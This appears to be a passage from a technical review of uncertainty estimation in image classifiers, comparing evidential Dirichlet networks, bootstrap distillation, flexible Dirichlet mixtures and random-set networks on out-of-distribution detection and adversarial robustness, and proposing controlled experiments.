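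This account also explains why Shen and colleagues found that detection generally improved on CIFAR-10, with four sets of unfamiliar pictures, as they lowered the penalty λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. The training pictures were the same each time, so the improvement did not come from greater knowledge. The lower penalty raised the target for familiar pictures, which left more room between their outputs and those for unfamiliar ones.

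I find the defence convincing for filtering out unfamiliar pictures, but it means that the scores' usefulness has to be tested for each kind of input. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) reports that the standard evidential network detected heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUC-PR of 70.2, compared with 75.0 for a simpler score, the highest softmax probability of an ordinary network. A score that reliably ranks house numbers below photographs of animals also may not rank attacked photographs of animals below clean ones.

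### Repairs

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single trained network, which has no source of variation that could shrink with more data. Their solution, bootstrap distillation, trains several networks on different random subsets of the data and then trains one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty fell as the training set grew. The method was also among the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures and at selective classification, with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100. A prediction still takes a single pass, but the method requires training all the other networks first.

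Yoon and Kim kept to one network and changed the distribution. Their flexible Dirichlet is a weighted mixture of K ordinary ones:

Σ wₖ · Dir(α + τ · eₖ), over all classes k

The vector eₖ has a 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere, so each component adds evidence τ to a different class. The network outputs the parameters α, the weights wₖ and τ. With two classes, α = (1, 1), equal weights and τ = 20, the mixture has one peak near certainty of the first class and another near certainty of the second. A single Dirichlet distribution with parameters above 1 has only one peak, so it can't represent a digit that is either almost surely a 7 or almost surely a 9 when it is unclear which. On an ambiguous handwritten digit like this, the flexible version put its peaks near 7 and 9.

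They repeated the data-size test with training sets of 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The flexible network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. The standard evidential network and DAEDL, a newer variant that estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a picture, showed no consistent trend. With a VGG16 network, the flexible network also separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers better than the standard one (AUC-PR 91.2 against 79.1). In separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, it led DAEDL by only 0.2 points.

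The steady fall is encouraging, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. Yoon and Kim also average a loss over examples, so copying the four coin tosses would leave their best output unchanged too. Since their loss has no direct penalty on α, the best output for the coin is again complete certainty. The fall probably comes from how the network trains, helped by a limit on how sharply its outputs can vary with its inputs. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty. Their main experiments include random corruptions but no adversarial attacks.

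### What the random-set target says

RS-NN avoids the penalty that causes trouble for Dirichlet networks, but its training target has a difficulty of its own. The target puts all the mass on the true class c. Möbius inversion gives {c} a mass of 1, and for a set that contains c and n other classes, with n at least 1, the ones in the target cancel:

m(A) = 1 − n + n(n − 1)/2 − … = (1 − 1)ⁿ = 0

The credal width is therefore zero for every training picture, however blurred or unusual, because no example carries a label like "cat or dog".

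Even for ambiguous pictures, a perfectly fitted RS-NN outputs an ordinary probability vector. Suppose the training set contains many similar blurs, half labelled "cat" and half labelled "dog". Binary cross-entropy is lowest when each output equals the share of these pictures whose label is in the set, which is 0.5 for {cat}, 0.5 for {dog} and 1 for {cat, dog}. The mass on the pair is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The output for a blur therefore has high entropy and no width, as in the coin example and unlike the Swahili word example.

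This behaviour is correct in one respect, because epistemic uncertainty should be zero with unlimited data. A penalised Dirichlet network, by contrast, remains uncertain however much data it is trained on. The problem arises with limited data, because the loss does not specify how wide the credal set should be. Any width at test time is a by-product of imperfect fit and generalisation.

Two kinds of by-product seem likely. First, the outputs for overlapping sets may disagree. For example, 0.9 for {cat, dog} but only 0.5 for {cat} and 0.1 for {dog} leaves a mass of 0.3 on the pair. Second, all the outputs may be low. If each of the ten single classes gets 0.05 and the larger sets add nothing, RS-NN assigns the missing 0.5 to the set of all classes and reports a width of 0.5. The first kind resembles disagreement within an ensemble, and both could well be more common on unfamiliar pictures.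 But the second does not depend on using sets of classes, since ten ordinary sigmoid outputs would give the same warning.

### The evidence for credal width

Manchingal and colleagues have evidence that the width is informative. The table gives its average and standard deviation for familiar pictures and for two kinds of unfamiliar ones.

| Trained on | Familiar pictures | First unfamiliar set | Second unfamiliar set |
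|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 ± 0.044 | House numbers: 0.260 ± 0.322 | Landscapes and buildings: 0.587 ± 0.367 |
| MNIST | 0.001 ± 0.013 | Clothing: 0.070 ± 0.167 | Japanese characters: 0.103 ± 0.200 |

The CIFAR-10 network's intervals were on average 37 times as wide for pictures of house numbers as for CIFAR-10 test pictures. Within the CIFAR-10 test set, a density plot also shows wider and more scattered intervals for pictures that RS-NN misclassified. Neither pattern would be expected if the width were only numerical noise.

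Credal width makes little sense as an amount of ignorance, though. No digit is a correct label for a picture of a shirt, so the width for clothing pictures should be near 1, but it averaged 0.07. For house numbers, the standard deviation of the width is larger than the mean, so many of those pictures probably got narrow intervals too. Like the Dirichlet scores, credal width looks more useful for ranking pictures than for measuring the network's lack of knowledge.

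The group argues that a wide credal set reflects a refusal to commit to one probability distribution when evidence is limited or conflicting, and they cite earlier work on imprecise probability that supports using the set's size as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. That work concerns credal sets that correctly represent someone's evidence, and whether a network's outputs do so is still in question. The group also found that width is much less correlated with confidence than entropy is. This low correlation shows that width and entropy measure different things, but it doesn't show that width measures ignorance.

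RS-NN's strongest results on unfamiliar pictures may not depend on the width. The uncertainty measure listed alongside them is the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, and any classifier could compute an entropy from its own output. In separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, RS-NN had an AUC-ROC of 94.9, compared with 93.1 for the softmax network and 93.8 for an ensemble of five. In separating it from landscapes and buildings, RS-NN scored 97.4, the softmax network 87.8 and the ensemble 94.3.

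The data-size test would be more informative. Someone could train RS-NN on 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, as Yoon and Kim did with their network, and check whether the average width on the same test set falls as the training set grows. Manchingal and colleagues don't report this test in their main results. Comparing the width for each picture with the spread of predictions across retrained networks would be better still, but it would take much more computation.

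### From ignorance to attacks

A network that passed all these tests might still fail to report high uncertainty on an attacked image, because the tests average over ordinary photographs, while an attacker chooses the image to fool the network. If the attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images around a typical original. If the uncertainty score were misleadingly low on one in 10¹⁰⁰ of these, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the problem, but an attacker following a gradient might find one of the roughly 10³⁶⁸⁰ misleading images.

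A score that faithfully measures epistemic uncertainty could still be low on an attacked image. Jürgens and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among networks trained on different samples. If an attack makes all of these networks give the same wrong answer, a faithful score should be low. Ledda and colleagues showed that attacks can cause such agreement, at least among the five networks of an ensemble whose gradients the attacker can use. Resampling the training data reveals only mistakes that depend on the sample, not those that every network of the same design makes.

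Uncertainty estimates can help when they are faithful at every point and not just on average, as they were in the linear regression of Arce and colleagues. Deep networks don't guarantee this. The distilled network that Kopetzki and colleagues attacked had learned its uncertainty from an ensemble, so its estimates were more likely to be faithful than the evidential network's. It kept more labels than the evidential network under moderate attacks but none under strong ones. The two networks had different losses and clean accuracies, so even the advantage under moderate attacks can't be attributed to better uncertainty.

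To show that uncertainty causes robustness, an experiment would have to change only the quality of the uncertainty. For Dirichlet networks, it could use the targets from distillation, which give each training picture a mean prediction and a strength that reflects how closely the ensemble agreed. One network would train on these targets. A second, with the same architecture and starting weights, would train on the same means but with the strengths shuffled among pictures of the same class. Both would be trained on the same predictions and the same overall amounts of evidence, but within each class, the second network's strengths would no longer be tied to which pictures the ensemble was unsure of.

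A similar comparison for RS-NN would use one network with the sets of similar-looking classes that the method selects, and another with the same sets after randomly shuffling the class names. The number of outputs, the sizes of the sets and their overlaps would stay the same, so any protection that RS-NN gets from resembling an output code should too. If the second network's widths were just as informative on clean and unfamiliar pictures, we could conclude nothing about attacks from the comparison, but we would learn that the choice of sets matters less than the method's design implies.

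Both experiments would need attacks that can get past gradient masking, and a check that gradients vanish equally often in the two networks. Otherwise a difference might only show that one network masks its gradients better. Training several pairs from different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. If robust accuracy fell whenever the link between uncertainty and lack of knowledge was broken, that would be good evidence for the original claim. If only the flagging of errors got worse, the link would help a system decide when to abstain, but it would not explain why the network keeps the right label under attack.
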